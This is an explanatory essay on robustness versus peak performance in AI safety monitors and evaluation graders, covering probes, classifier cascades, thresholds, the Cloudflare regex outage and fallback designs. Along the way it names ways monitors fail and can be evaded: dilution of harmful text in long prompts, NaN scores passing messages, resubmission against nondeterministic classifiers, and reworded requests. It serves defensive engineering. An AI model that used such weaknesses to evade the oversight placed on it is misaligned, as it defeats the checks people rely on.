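# Robustness versus peak performance in AI monitoring and evaluation software

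## What does it mean for a monitor or an evaluation tool to be robust?

A monitor examines an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states while people are using the model, and determines whether to flag or block them. An evaluation harness runs a model on a set of tasks and records the results. The part of the harness that checks whether an answer is correct is called the grader. Robustness is the degree to which a monitor or harness works correctly on invalid, unusual or stressful inputs. Peak performance is the best speed or accuracy it reaches on the inputs its makers built and tuned it for.

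Peak performance doesn't guarantee robustness, because real inputs are messier than test sets. Users paste in whole code repositories, switch languages mid-sentence and upload files that break off halfway. A monitor with excellent test scores may handle unforeseen inputs badly, meaning inputs of a kind that neither its design nor its test set covered. Protecting against them usually takes more computing time or engineering work, or slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases.

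### Correct, robust, reliable

Definitions of robustness in software predate language models, and they differ. A 1990 glossary from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines it as the degree to which a system can function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In "Software quality", the opening chapter of the textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction*, Bertrand Meyer calls software correct if it performs the tasks defined in its specification (the statement of what it should do) and robust if it reacts appropriately to conditions outside that specification. By Meyer's definition, once a designer specifies what should happen on a garbled file, handling garbled files becomes a matter of correctness rather than robustness.

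*Code Complete*, McConnell's handbook for programmers, places correctness and robustness at opposite ends of a scale. It defines correctness as never returning an inaccurate result, even if that means returning none, and robustness as keeping the software running, even if some results are inaccurate. A video game that receives an invalid colour should reuse the last one and keep running, but a program that displays X-rays should show an error message or shut down.

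So "our monitor is robust" can mean that it gets unusual inputs right or that it never crashes, and the second is much easier to achieve. A very small monitor shows the difference:

```python
def flag(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores) > 0.5
```

The program takes a list of suspicion scores between 0 and 1, one for each word of a message, and flags the message if their average is above 0.5. Suppose the specification guarantees a non-empty list of ordinary numbers. The program is fast and correct on every such list (apart from rounding when the average is almost exactly 0.5). But if the list is empty, the program divides by zero and stops with an error. If one score is NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined result, the average is also NaN, the comparison with 0.5 is false, and the message passes whatever its other scores are. In Meyer's terms, the program is correct but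 not robust.

A programmer in a hurry might catch the error on empty lists and return "not flagged". The program would then keep running, which is robustness in McConnell's sense. It may have become less robust in the IEEE sense, because an empty list can mean either that the message was empty or that an earlier step failed to read the file. A more careful version would check that the list is non-empty and all its numbers are finite, and otherwise return "no verdict" and pass the message to someone else. These checks add work for every message, though almost none of the messages need them.

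None of these checks fixes a deeper weakness in the specification. Ten alarming words in a message of ten thousand barely change the average, so the program lets the message through, as specified. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) count this as a failure too, because a service can fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the job badly.

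Nobody can write down what makes a text harmful in every case, so the specification of a monitor that learns from examples is always in doubt. In practice, the tests serve as the specification. Wilson (2009) argues in *Quality Matters* that any program's specification is no more than the tests it passes and the checks built into it, and that anything beyond them has "unknown correctness". His example is `strcmp`, a standard C function that compares two strings. His first draft gave different answers under different compilers for character codes from 128 to 255, which are used for accented letters and non-Latin scripts. The tests he prints use only plain lower-case letters, so the faulty draft would have passed them.

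An engineer can measure a monitor's performance on very long messages, or on messages in Swahili, once someone has thought of collecting them, but has to use judgement for kinds of message that nobody has thought of. Wilson's conclusion that robustness is a matter of judgement and that nobody can measure it therefore seems too strong for monitors.

Reliability also concerns performance over time. McConnell, as quoted by Wilson, defines it as the ability to perform under stated conditions whenever required, with long intervals between failures. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, uses the word to mean correctness and robustness together. By McConnell's definition, the two-line program could be perfectly reliable, since it would run for a year without a fault if it received no empty list or NaN in that time. Its clean record would depend partly on the inputs it happened to receive.

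"Peak performance" is also ambiguous, since programmers usually use "performance" to mean speed and machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean accuracy. Pursuing either can lead a designer to build a fragile tool. Avižienis and colleagues describe faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, often to preserve acceptable performance, and recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong. A typical example would be having a monitor read only the first few thousand words of each message to keep it fast.

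### What the software takes in, returns and costs

The simplest monitors are rule-based filters, which check text against a fixed list of phrases or patterns and report whether there is a match. A filter needs only a few string comparisons on an ordinary processor, and anyone who reads the list can predict its output. But it can miss a listed phrase that has been misspelled or translated.

An activation probe reads numbers instead of text. As a language model processes a message, it computes a long list of numbers, an activation vector, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. The probe is a small classifier that takes those vectors as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design, for a message of *n*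 tokens with activation vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe computes

*f* = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Training sets the weights *w* and a constant *b*. The logistic function σ maps *f* + *b* to a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the message if that value exceeds a threshold τ. Apart from σ, this is the averaging program above with learned scores, and it has the same trouble with a short harmful passage in a very long prompt. The monitor needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of the language-model classifiers they compared them with.

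A prompted classifier is a language model instructed to judge a text. It writes a response, and an ordinary program extracts the verdict. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a classifier about as capable as the model it monitors may double the cost of handling each request. Developers can also train a smaller language model specially for the job. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier system of this kind added 23% to the computation, and describes an effort to reduce that. A cascade can save money by having a cheap classifier decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to an expensive classifier.

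An evaluation harness takes in a model and a set of tasks and returns a table of scores with a record of every run. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. Most of the expense usually comes from running the model under test, often several times per task because its outputs vary. A harness has bugs like any other program, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends giving it the same unit and integration tests as other software.

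The grader inside the harness takes in an answer, a transcript or the final state of a test environment, and returns a pass, a fail or a score. For an agent that books flights, a good grader checks the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's claim that it has booked. Anthropic compares code, language models and people as graders. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language models can handle free text, but they cost more and their verdicts can change from run to run. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

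### Thresholds and the arithmetic of rare harm

A monitor that produces a score needs a threshold above which it flags an input. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) but raises the miss rate (the share of harmful inputs not flagged), so somebody has to decide how to trade one against the other. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for harmless questions about cybersecurity. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

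For a safety tool, a tenfold preference for avoiding false alarms over avoiding misses looks odd until one counts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a million harmless requests produce 1,000 false alarms. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive alongside them:

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
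| 0.1% | 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one, so at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, even a monitor that catches every harmful request is wrong in ten flags out of eleven. If each flag blocks an answer, the monitor blocks about a thousand legitimate answers per million requests, and if flags go to a reviewer instead, most of the messages the reviewer reads are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of real traffic and that the new one flagged 0.05%, which comes to 3,800 and 500 per million requests. Some of those refusals and flags were presumably correct, so these figures are upper limits on the false alarms.

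Overall rates can also hide a complete failure on a small group of inputs. For example, a monitor might miss every harmful request in one language, which accounts for 2% of harmful requests, and 10% of those in other languages. Its overall miss rate would be 11.8%, which doesn't reveal the failure in that one language. Engineers therefore score slices separately, where a slice is a subset of inputs that share a property such as length or language. Kramár and colleagues report nine error rates for each classifier, and these rates vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary short requests and 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions.

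A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in training or testing and the mix in use. Kramár and colleagues built shifts into their experiment. They trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, and they kept very long prompts out of the training data for most of their probes. These are good tests of shifts that someone had already identified. Unforeseen inputs are harder to prepare for because no part of the test data represents them yet.

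All of these rates depend on a test oracle, which is any way of deciding whether a program's output on a given input is right. A sorting program's output is easy to check, because the list only has to be in order with nothing missing. For a monitor, the oracle is usually an expert's label, and experts make mistakes and disagree. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors they measured. A grader is itself an oracle for the answers of the model under test, so checking the grader requires a second oracle, usually a person.

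### Four ways to fail

Avižienis and colleagues sort failures by whether a service's content is wrong, whether its timing is wrong, and whether all its users see the same thing. This gives four cases for a monitor or grader that receives an unforeseen input.

The tool can return a wrong verdict, as the small program does on a NaN. Nothing signals the failure, so the operator may learn of it months later or never.

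The tool may return no verdict. The small program crashes on an empty list, and a prompted classifier may write a response from which the surrounding program cannot extract a decision. The operator can at least see that something failed. McConnell's example of a safe response is a radiation machine for cancer patients, which should shut down when it receives bad dosage data. A monitor on live traffic has no neutral option, because the message must either go through (fail open) or stop (fail closed). When a grader returns no verdict, however, the harness can record the task as ungraded, as long as it does not count the missing verdict as a wrong answer.

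A monitor can return its verdict too late. Meyer gives the example of a weather model that takes twenty-four hours to predict the next day's weather. A monitor that finishes after the user has read the answer can still help an investigation, but it can no longer block the answer. Very long inputs are an obvious cause of such delays.

A monitor can also return different verdicts on the same input. A language-model classifier may change its verdict from one run to the next, and two servers may disagree because they run different versions of the monitor. If a classifier flags a certain message 75% of the time, and each run is independent, the chance that it flags the message three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. An app that sends the message three times because of network errors, with no intent to evade the monitor, therefore has about a 58% chance of getting it through at least once.

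Programmers can turn one of these failures into another, sometimes without noticing. For example, a time limit turns a late verdict into no verdict. The hastily written error handler described earlier replaces a missing verdict with a wrong one, which is worse because the missing verdict was the only visible sign of trouble.

### Accidents and evasion

Some unusual inputs reach a monitor by accident, and others come from people who are trying to get past it. Avižienis and colleagues similarly divide faults into nonmalicious ones and malicious ones, which someone introduces to cause harm. They add that engineers studying dependability eventually realised that nonmalicious faults were only part of the problem.

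Good results on accidental novelty do not show that a monitor will withstand deliberate evasion, because ordinary users do not know where it is weak and reach a weak spot only by chance. Suppose a monitor fails on one harmful request in 100,000, and that 100 requests in every million are harmful. Ordinary traffic will then produce about one miss in a billion requests. Someone who searches for the failing request and finds it can send it every time, so that rate no longer applies to them. Success against evasion does not show that a monitor handles accidental novelty either, since people who spend weeks trying to outwit a classifier have little reason to send it inputs such as a corrupted spreadsheet.

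A single monitor's miss rate can vary widely between kinds of input. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 3% of harmful requests in very long prompts, although they had trained it only on short ones, and 42% of harmful requests that another language model had reworded to disguise their purpose.

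## When is the slower, more reliable program the better choice?

Programmers usually choose between sorting methods on speed alone. *Beyond efficiency* (Ackley, 2013) compares three methods when one part of the program is unreliable. Each method sorted a shuffled deck of 52 cards by passing two cards at a time to a separate component, the comparator, which reported their order. The comparator gave a random answer on 10% of comparisons.

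Ackley scored each finished deck by adding up every card's distance from its proper position. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a reversed one scores 1,352, and a shuffled one would average 901 if left unsorted. Bubble sort, a notoriously slow method, had the lowest average error over 1,000 decks. It goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Ackley estimated that it would need years to sort a billion items, while quicksort took less than ten minutes on his laptop.

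Quicksort picks one card, divides the others into a lower and a higher pile, and then sorts each pile. If a wrong comparison puts a two in the higher pile, no later step compares it with the lower pile. Merge sort combines two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the lower of their front cards, so one wrong comparison can put a king ahead of a whole run of low cards. In bubble sort, a wrong comparison moves a card by one position, and a later pass will often correct it.

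Ackley then made the fast methods repeat each comparison six times and use the most common answer, which made them competitive with bubble sort. If a random answer is wrong half the time, a single comparison is wrong 5% of the time, and the majority answer from six (with ties broken at random) is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But for 52 cards, the repetition raises merge sort's maximum from 249 comparisons to 1,494, while a standard bubble sort needs at most 1,326.

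The repair, repeating each comparison, also relies on the errors being independent. In a second test, the comparator also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. With six repetitions, the errors of both fast methods still exceeded 250. Similarly, running a prompted classifier three times on a message in a language it handles badly may produce the same mistake three times.

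This experiment tested the effect of faulty parts, not strange inputs, since every deck was ordinary. Ackley claims more broadly that robustness needs redundancy and that optimising for efficiency removes it. One small experiment can't establish that for software in general, and Ackley grants that efficiency is key "when demands exceed resources".

### Strange inputs and the Cloudflare outage

Rule-based filters often use regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. `.` stands for any character and `*` means "repeated any number of times, including none", so `.*=` matches any text followed by an equals sign. An engine is the program that checks a text against a pattern. *SoK*, a review of the field by Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), reports that engines have typically followed one of two designs. A backtracking engine tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text and goes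 back to try another if that fails. A linear-time engine follows every possible way at once, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Both are fast enough for most patterns and most inputs.

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, used a backtracking engine in its firewall, which checks web requests against a long list of rules and blocks those that look like attacks. This is roughly what a monitor does with a language model's traffic. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how one new rule took down the company's service for 27 minutes. An engineer released the rule at 13:42 UTC, and the first alert came three minutes later. The rule had used up the capacity of the processors that handle web traffic on Cloudflare's servers around the world, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages.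 The team at first mistook the problem for an attack. The engineer had released the rule in a mode that only measures how well a rule works and blocks nothing, but the firewall still had to run it on real traffic.

The critical part of the rule amounts to `.*.*=.*`, meaning anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. To match it against the text `x=x`, a backtracking engine first lets the opening `.*` take all three characters, which leaves nothing for the equals sign. It goes back, gives the last `x` to the second `.*`, and fails again. After several more attempts the first `.*` holds only the first `x`, the second holds nothing, and the equals sign finally fits. Graham-Cumming counts the steps:

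| Text | Steps |
|---|---|
| `x=x` | 23 |
| `x=xx` | 33 |
| `x=xxx` | 45 |
| `x=` followed by twenty `x`s | 555 |

All four counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15, where *n* is the number of `x`s after the equals sign. If the formula continues to hold, a thousand `x`s would take just over a million steps.

Texts that don't match can take even more steps, because the engine has to try every possibility before failing. Twenty `x`s with no equals sign take 4,067 steps. This is a drawback for a filter, since most of the traffic it checks is harmless and shouldn't match.

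Small changes to a pattern can also have large effects. Adding a semicolon at the end raises the count for `x=x` from 23 to 90, and the count for the text with twenty `x`s from 555 to 5,353. For some patterns, the count grows exponentially with the length of the text. EPFL's *Adding linear-time lookbehinds to RE2* reports timings for the pattern `(a*)*b` on texts containing only the letter `a`. Twenty-five letters take 350 milliseconds, thirty take 3.6 seconds and thirty-five take 37 seconds. A programmer who stopped testing at twenty-five letters might dismiss the delay as minor.

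The rule had passed Cloudflare's test suite, which sent the firewall a huge collection of requests, some that it should block and some that it should let through. But the suite didn't check for excessive processor use, and the logs showed no increase in the suite's total running time. The firewall had once had a protection against runaway expressions, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while restructuring the code to reduce the firewall's processor use.

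I think of the tests as the more instructive failure, because they examined only the verdicts.

 Whether a verdict arrives in time depends on the input as well, and a test suite of short, familiar requests says little about it.

After the outage, Cloudflare moved the firewall to a linear-time engine. Ken Thompson published the underlying method in 1968, and *Linear Matching of JavaScript Regular Expressions* (Barrière and Pit-Claudel, 2023) explains why it works. If two partial matches have reached the same point in both the pattern and the text, any continuation that completes one will also complete the other, so the engine can merge them. For `.*.*=.*`, it reads each character once and updates a short list of the points it could have reached in the pattern. A text of ten thousand characters takes ten thousand updates, whatever the characters are.

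Google built RE2, a widely used engine of this kind, partly because backtracking engines could crash its server programs by exhausting the fixed memory set aside for nested steps, according to Google's *RE2* (2010). RE2 can be slower, according to its documentation, Google's *RE2, a regular expression library*. A backtracking engine tests alternatives one after another and is fast when the first one usually fits. RE2 evaluates them all together, which adds some overhead, and Google does not aim to make it the fastest engine in all circumstances.

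RE2 also leaves out two features:

- A backreference requires an earlier piece of the text to occur again, as in a pattern that finds any word typed twice in a row.
- A look-around checks what comes before or after a point without including it in the match, as in a pattern that finds a number only if a dollar sign precedes it.

Backreferences make matching NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Look-arounds are less of a problem, because Barrière and Pit-Claudel showed that an engine can match them in linear time. The EPFL group added one kind to a copy of RE2 with a patch of just under 300 lines. Engineers had given up look-arounds for robustness only because they lacked a better algorithm.

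Cloudflare later reported no measurable difference in processor use after the change, and fewer extreme running times among the slowest 5% and 1% of cases. Many programmers still have to opt in to this protection, however. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined the standard engines of nine programming languages and rated Rust and Go safe, six others partly safe, and Python, the usual language for machine-learning tools, not safe. Python programmers can install RE2 as an add-on.

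A linear-time engine guarantees only that matching finishes in reasonable time. Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, allows two encodings of "ü", one as a single character and one as a "u" followed by a separate character for the dots. They look identical on a screen, but an RE2 pattern written with the first doesn't match the second. A filter for German text could therefore be fast on every input and still miss a listed word, unless another step first converts all text to one form.

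### Counting the cost of errors

Most choices between monitors are harder than Cloudflare's, because the robust option does worse on ordinary inputs. Take two invented monitors. Monitor A gives the wrong verdict on 0.5% of familiar inputs and 60% of unusual ones. Monitor B is slower, and gives the wrong verdict on 1% of familiar inputs and 10% of unusual ones. If *u* is the share of inputs that are unusual, their overall error rates are

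A: 0.5% · (1 − *u*) + 60% · *u*

B: 1% · (1 − *u*) + 10% · *u*

| Share of unusual inputs | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 2.8% |

On a test set of familiar inputs, A makes half as many errors as B, but its accuracy is only half a percentage point higher. On unusual inputs, B's accuracy is fifty points higher. The two programs therefore tie overall when about 1% of inputs are unusual, and B is better above that level. To choose between them, an engineer doesn't need a precise value of *u*, the share of unusual inputs, only good evidence of whether it is above or below 1%.

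Counting errors is enough only if they all do the same harm, and a miss rarely does the same harm as a false alarm. Suppose the monitors read 20,000 messages that an earlier check has marked as suspicious. One in ten is harmful, and 1,000 (5%) are unusual, including 100 harmful ones. A makes 695 errors and B makes 290. Suppose also that A flags too many unusual messages and all its errors are false alarms, while B misses all 100 harmful unusual messages and its other 190 errors are false alarms. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as *c*, A's errors total 695 and B's total 190 + 100*c*. A is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm, even though A makes more than twice as many errors.

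In practice the ratio can be far higher than five. If there were a million harmless requests for every 100 harmful ones, the weights that Kramár and colleagues gave to the two error rates would make one missed harmful request count as much as 1,000 false alarms.

A time limit can also reverse the ranking. Suppose 5% of inputs are unusual again, all errors count equally, and the monitor has to answer before the user sees the model's reply. Suppose also that A always answers in time and that a late verdict counts as an error. If B is late on 4% of messages, and is equally likely to be late whether its verdict is right or wrong, its error rate rises from 1.5% to 5.4%, compared with 3.5% for A. Their error rates are equal when B is late on about 2% of messages.

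Under a time limit, the slowest few per cent of cases matter most, and a program with a good average can do badly on them. A backtracking regular-expression engine is usually quick, but a single bad combination of pattern and text can delay it for minutes. RE2 may take slightly longer on an ordinary message and still be the safer choice for a monitor with a deadline.

### What speed is worth

A monitor's speed can also limit how much traffic it checks. Suppose a slow monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but its operator can run it on only one request in ten, chosen at random. It then catches 9.5% of all harmful requests. A fast monitor that catches 60% and runs on every request catches more than six times as many. The slow monitor could still be useful for estimating how much the fast one misses. The next section covers cascades, which use both monitors and aim to catch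 more harmful requests by choosing which traffic the slow one checks.

Operators may also switch off a check that slows everything else down, which leaves them without its protection. At 14:07 on the day of the outage, Cloudflare disabled its firewall worldwide, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. Graham-Cumming describes this as the step that restored service. The firewall stayed off for 45 minutes, until 14:52, although the company's other protections kept running.

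Redundancy costs money even when nothing goes wrong. *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, an essay on the software engineer's blog Made of Bugs, points out that copies of a service can cover for one another only if they have enough spare capacity to take over a failed copy's work. With two equal copies, half of the total capacity has to stay free in normal operation or do only work that can stop at once. With five copies, the share is a fifth. For a monitor that runs on large language models, that could mean paying for a lot of idle hardware.

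The same essay explains why fast code is often fragile. Programmers gain speed by building assumptions about the problem into the code, which becomes hard to change when those assumptions stop holding. Carefully tuned programs on a single machine can run 10 to 100 times faster than systems spread over many machines, but may fail when the data no longer fit on that machine. Made of Bugs still accepts that extreme efficiency can be the right goal when margins are thin or when the demands on a system are unlikely to change much. Some programs can also be made more efficient without becoming less robust, because they were wasteful to begin with.

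There is a good case for the faster program when inputs are stable and a wrong verdict does little harm. A grader that checks whether multiple-choice answers are A, B, C or D may need little more than a fast comparison, provided it reports anything else as ungraded. Developers of a monitor for a public chatbot have much less reason to assume stable inputs, because users can change what they send from one day to the next.

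### Choosing without knowing the rates

The expected-cost calculation requires error rates on unusual inputs. These are the hardest figures to get because they also have to cover kinds of input that nobody has thought of. The share of unusual inputs is uncertain too, and it can jump when a product launches in a new country or accepts a new file format.

One way to choose without a single best estimate is to compare how much worse each option could turn out to be than the other. Suppose the engineer accepts the error rates in the example but knows only that between 0% and 5% of inputs will be unusual. A's error rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher than B's, while B's could be at most half a point higher than A's. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smaller worst-case disadvantage, which here is B.

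However, the answer depends on the range. If the engineer could be sure that no more than 1.5% of inputs would be unusual, A's worst loss would be about a quarter of a point, and an engineer following the rule would choose A. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each value in the range is, so an engineer who includes far-fetched possibilities will nearly always choose the cautious option.

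Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues for preferring the tolerable to the optimal when failure would do serious harm. Monitor B is tolerable in this sense because it is never the best on familiar inputs but doesn't fail badly on unusual ones. An average error rate can understate B's advantage, because errors on unusual inputs tend to arrive together. If a large customer starts sending a new file format, Monitor A may give hundreds of wrong verdicts in one morning. A review team that could handle that many over a month may be unable to cope with them all at once.

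The case for the slower program is weaker when failures do little harm and are easy to reverse. A developer who scores a model every hour during training can reasonably use a fast grader that fails on oddly formatted answers, as long as the harness saves the answers and a slower grader checks them before anyone publishes the results.

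## Can a fast method be combined with a reliable one?

A program can run a fast method first, check the result, and run a slower method only if the check fails. Sorting is an easy case. After quicksort sorts a deck of 52 cards, the program can count the cards and confirm their order in 51 comparisons. If the check fails, or if quicksort crashes or runs out of time, the program sorts the original deck with a slower method that its developers trust.

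Suppose the fast method costs *F*, the check costs *K*, the slow method costs *S*, and the check fails on a share *p* of inputs. The average cost is

*F* + *K* + *p* · *S*

A program can run the fast method, check the result, and run the slower, reliable method only if the check fails. When failures are rare, the average running time is close to that of the fast method plus the check. On an input that fails, the program runs all three steps, so its worst case is slower than the slow method alone.

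The check also has to be more reliable than the method it checks. Ackley's faulty comparator gave the wrong order 5% of the time. If the check used that comparator, it would reject a perfectly sorted deck about 93% of the time.

### Geometry with a proved error bound

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in floating point. The common "double precision" form keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding rarely matters, but it can make programs that base decisions on geometry fail. *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* (Shewchuk, 1996) describes tests that are almost as fast as ordinary arithmetic and give the exact decision.

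One of them, the orientation test, determines whether three points *a*, *b* and *c* run clockwise or counterclockwise. Writing *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the horizontal and vertical coordinates of *a*, it needs the sign of

*D* = (*a*₁ − *c*₁)(*b*₂ − *c*₂) − (*a*₂ − *c*₂)(*b*₁ − *c*₁)

A positive *D* means counterclockwise, a negative *D* means clockwise, and zero means that the points lie on one line. The test first computes the two products, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and their difference *A* in ordinary arithmetic. It then computes a limit on how far rounding can have moved *A* from the true value:

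*E* = (3ε + 16ε²)(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|), where ε = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶

If |*A*| is greater than *E*, rounding cannot have changed the sign of *A*, and the test returns that sign. For the points (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), the products are 6 and 1, so *A* is 6 − 1 = 5. *E* is about 0.000000000000002, so the test returns a positive sign and stops.

For the points (1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,000), (1,000,000,000, 999,999,999) and (0, 0), the true products are 10¹⁸ − 1 and 10¹⁸, so *D* is −1 and the points run clockwise. But double precision rounds 10¹⁸ − 1 to 10¹⁸, so *A* is 0, which would wrongly put the points on one line. *E* is about 666, so the test rejects the result and continues.

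The second stage recovers the rounding error of each multiplication. It stores the first product as two numbers, 10¹⁸ and −1, and subtracts the second product to get −1. This result is exact because subtracting the coordinates of (0, 0) required no rounding. If those subtractions had needed rounding, a third stage would have added a correction for it, and a fourth would have computed *D* exactly if the sign was still uncertain. Each stage reuses work from earlier ones.

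On Shewchuk's workstation, the orientation test took 0.15 microseconds without any check, 0.28 when the first stage was enough, and 8.35 when it needed all four. He then built the tests into programs that connect points into a mesh of triangles (in two dimensions) or tetrahedra (in three). With a million random points in the plane, the checks added about 8% to the running time. He also tried tilted grids, which he chose because they produce many nearly undecidable cases:

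| Stage at which the orientation test ended | Flat grid, 1,000,000 points | Cubic grid, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,318,610 | 5,542,567 |
| Second | 121,081 | 602,344 |
| Third | 118 | 1,267,423 |
| Fourth | 3 | 28,185 |

The first stage settled nearly 99% of the tests on the flat grid but only about 74% on the cubic one. The robust program took 108.5 seconds on the cubic grid. The version without checks never finished, because a rounding error made the mesh inconsistent and caused an endless loop.

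A check can also be correct but too cautious to be useful. Shewchuk compared his tests with code from an earlier tool called LN, which used a looser error limit and went straight to exact arithmetic whenever a result fell within it. For a million points placed around a circle, LN used exact arithmetic in all of the roughly four million tests of whether a point lay inside a circle. The program took 215 seconds with LN's tests, 65 with Shewchuk's and 60 with no checks.

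Shewchuk's guarantee applies when the processor rounds every operation to the nearest available number and no number is too large or too small for the format. Under those conditions, it holds for all inputs, including ones nobody tested.

### Answers that come with a proof

Some programs can return evidence for their answers. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with each answer, and a simple checker uses the witness to prove that this particular answer is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, know of more than a hundred such algorithms. (This McConnell is not the author of *Code Complete*.)

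Their examples include the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 252 and 198, it is 18. The certifying version of Euclid's ancient method also returns the numbers 4 and −5 as a witness, because

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18

The checker confirms this sum and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Together, these prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the sum, which is 18. A faulty program might return 9, which also divides both numbers, but it couldn't produce a valid witness for 9 because adding or subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

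Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted this approach after finding a bug. Their software library, LEDA, included a test of whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning that someone could draw it on paper without any lines crossing. They added the test in 1991 after trying it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The published algorithm was correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it that took Mehlhorn and Näher several days to find.

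The program already returned a layout that the user could check when it declared a graph planar, but it gave no evidence when it declared a graph non-planar. A theorem from the 1920s states that every non-planar graph contains one of two particular patterns, so the program could return that pattern as evidence. The first certifying version was much slower than the original on large graphs, and the developers needed more time to find one that was as fast.

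Monitors have the same gap, and no known theorem fills it. A classifier that flags a message can quote the offending passage, which a reviewer can check quickly. When it labels a million-word prompt harmless, there is no obvious equivalent that would let the reviewer check for a miss, which is the more dangerous error.

Designers of evaluation harnesses have more freedom because they choose the tasks. If a task asks a model to find the prime factors of a large number, the grader only has to multiply them and confirm that each is prime. Developers can even prove that a checker is correct. Rizkallah and colleagues did this for checkers from LEDA, according to *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*. But a checker only detects a bad answer, so the harness still needs a slower method or a person to supply the right one.

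### A simple controller in reserve

Checking a finished answer can be too late for software that steers a machine, because a bad command may already have caused damage. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which addresses this problem. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. A complex controller with good performance normally runs the machine, and a small switching program hands control to a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, when needed.

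Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. If the switching program checks the vehicle only every tenth of a second, it has to leave more room than that, because the complex controller might accelerate before the next check. At a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle would cover another metre and reach 10.1 metres per second, from which braking takes 25.5 metres. The switching program therefore has to hand over control to the simple controller once the wall is about 26.5 metres away. Calculating this distance requires the vehicle's maximum acceleration, but no information about how the complex controller works.

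An alternative is to build several different versions of the software and have them vote. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, summarises Sha's objection that dividing the development effort among several versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the designer combines them. In Sha's view, a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more than how different the versions are.

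### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade also has a first method, a fallback and a rule for switching between them. The first method is usually an activation probe and the fallback a prompted classifier. An important difference from Sha's design is that the fallback, a large language model, is the most complicated part of the system and the hardest to verify.

The switching rule uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the monitor lets the message through. If it is at or above τ₂, the monitor flags the message. Scores in between are uncertain, and the monitor defers those messages to the classifier. If the probe costs *c*ₚ per message, the classifier costs *c*ₗ, and the monitor defers a share *d* of all messages, the average cost is

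cost = *c*ₚ + *d* · *c*ₗ

A harmful message can get past the monitor in two ways. The probe may confidently let it through, or the probe may defer it and the classifier may miss it. Let *m* be the share of harmful messages that the probe confidently lets through, *h* the share that it defers, and *r* the share of those deferred messages that the classifier misses. Then

miss rate = *m* + *h* · *r*

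The formula for false alarms has the same form. *h* generally differs from *d*. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and a useful probe is confident about most of it, so *d* can be small even if the probe is uncertain about many of the harmful messages.

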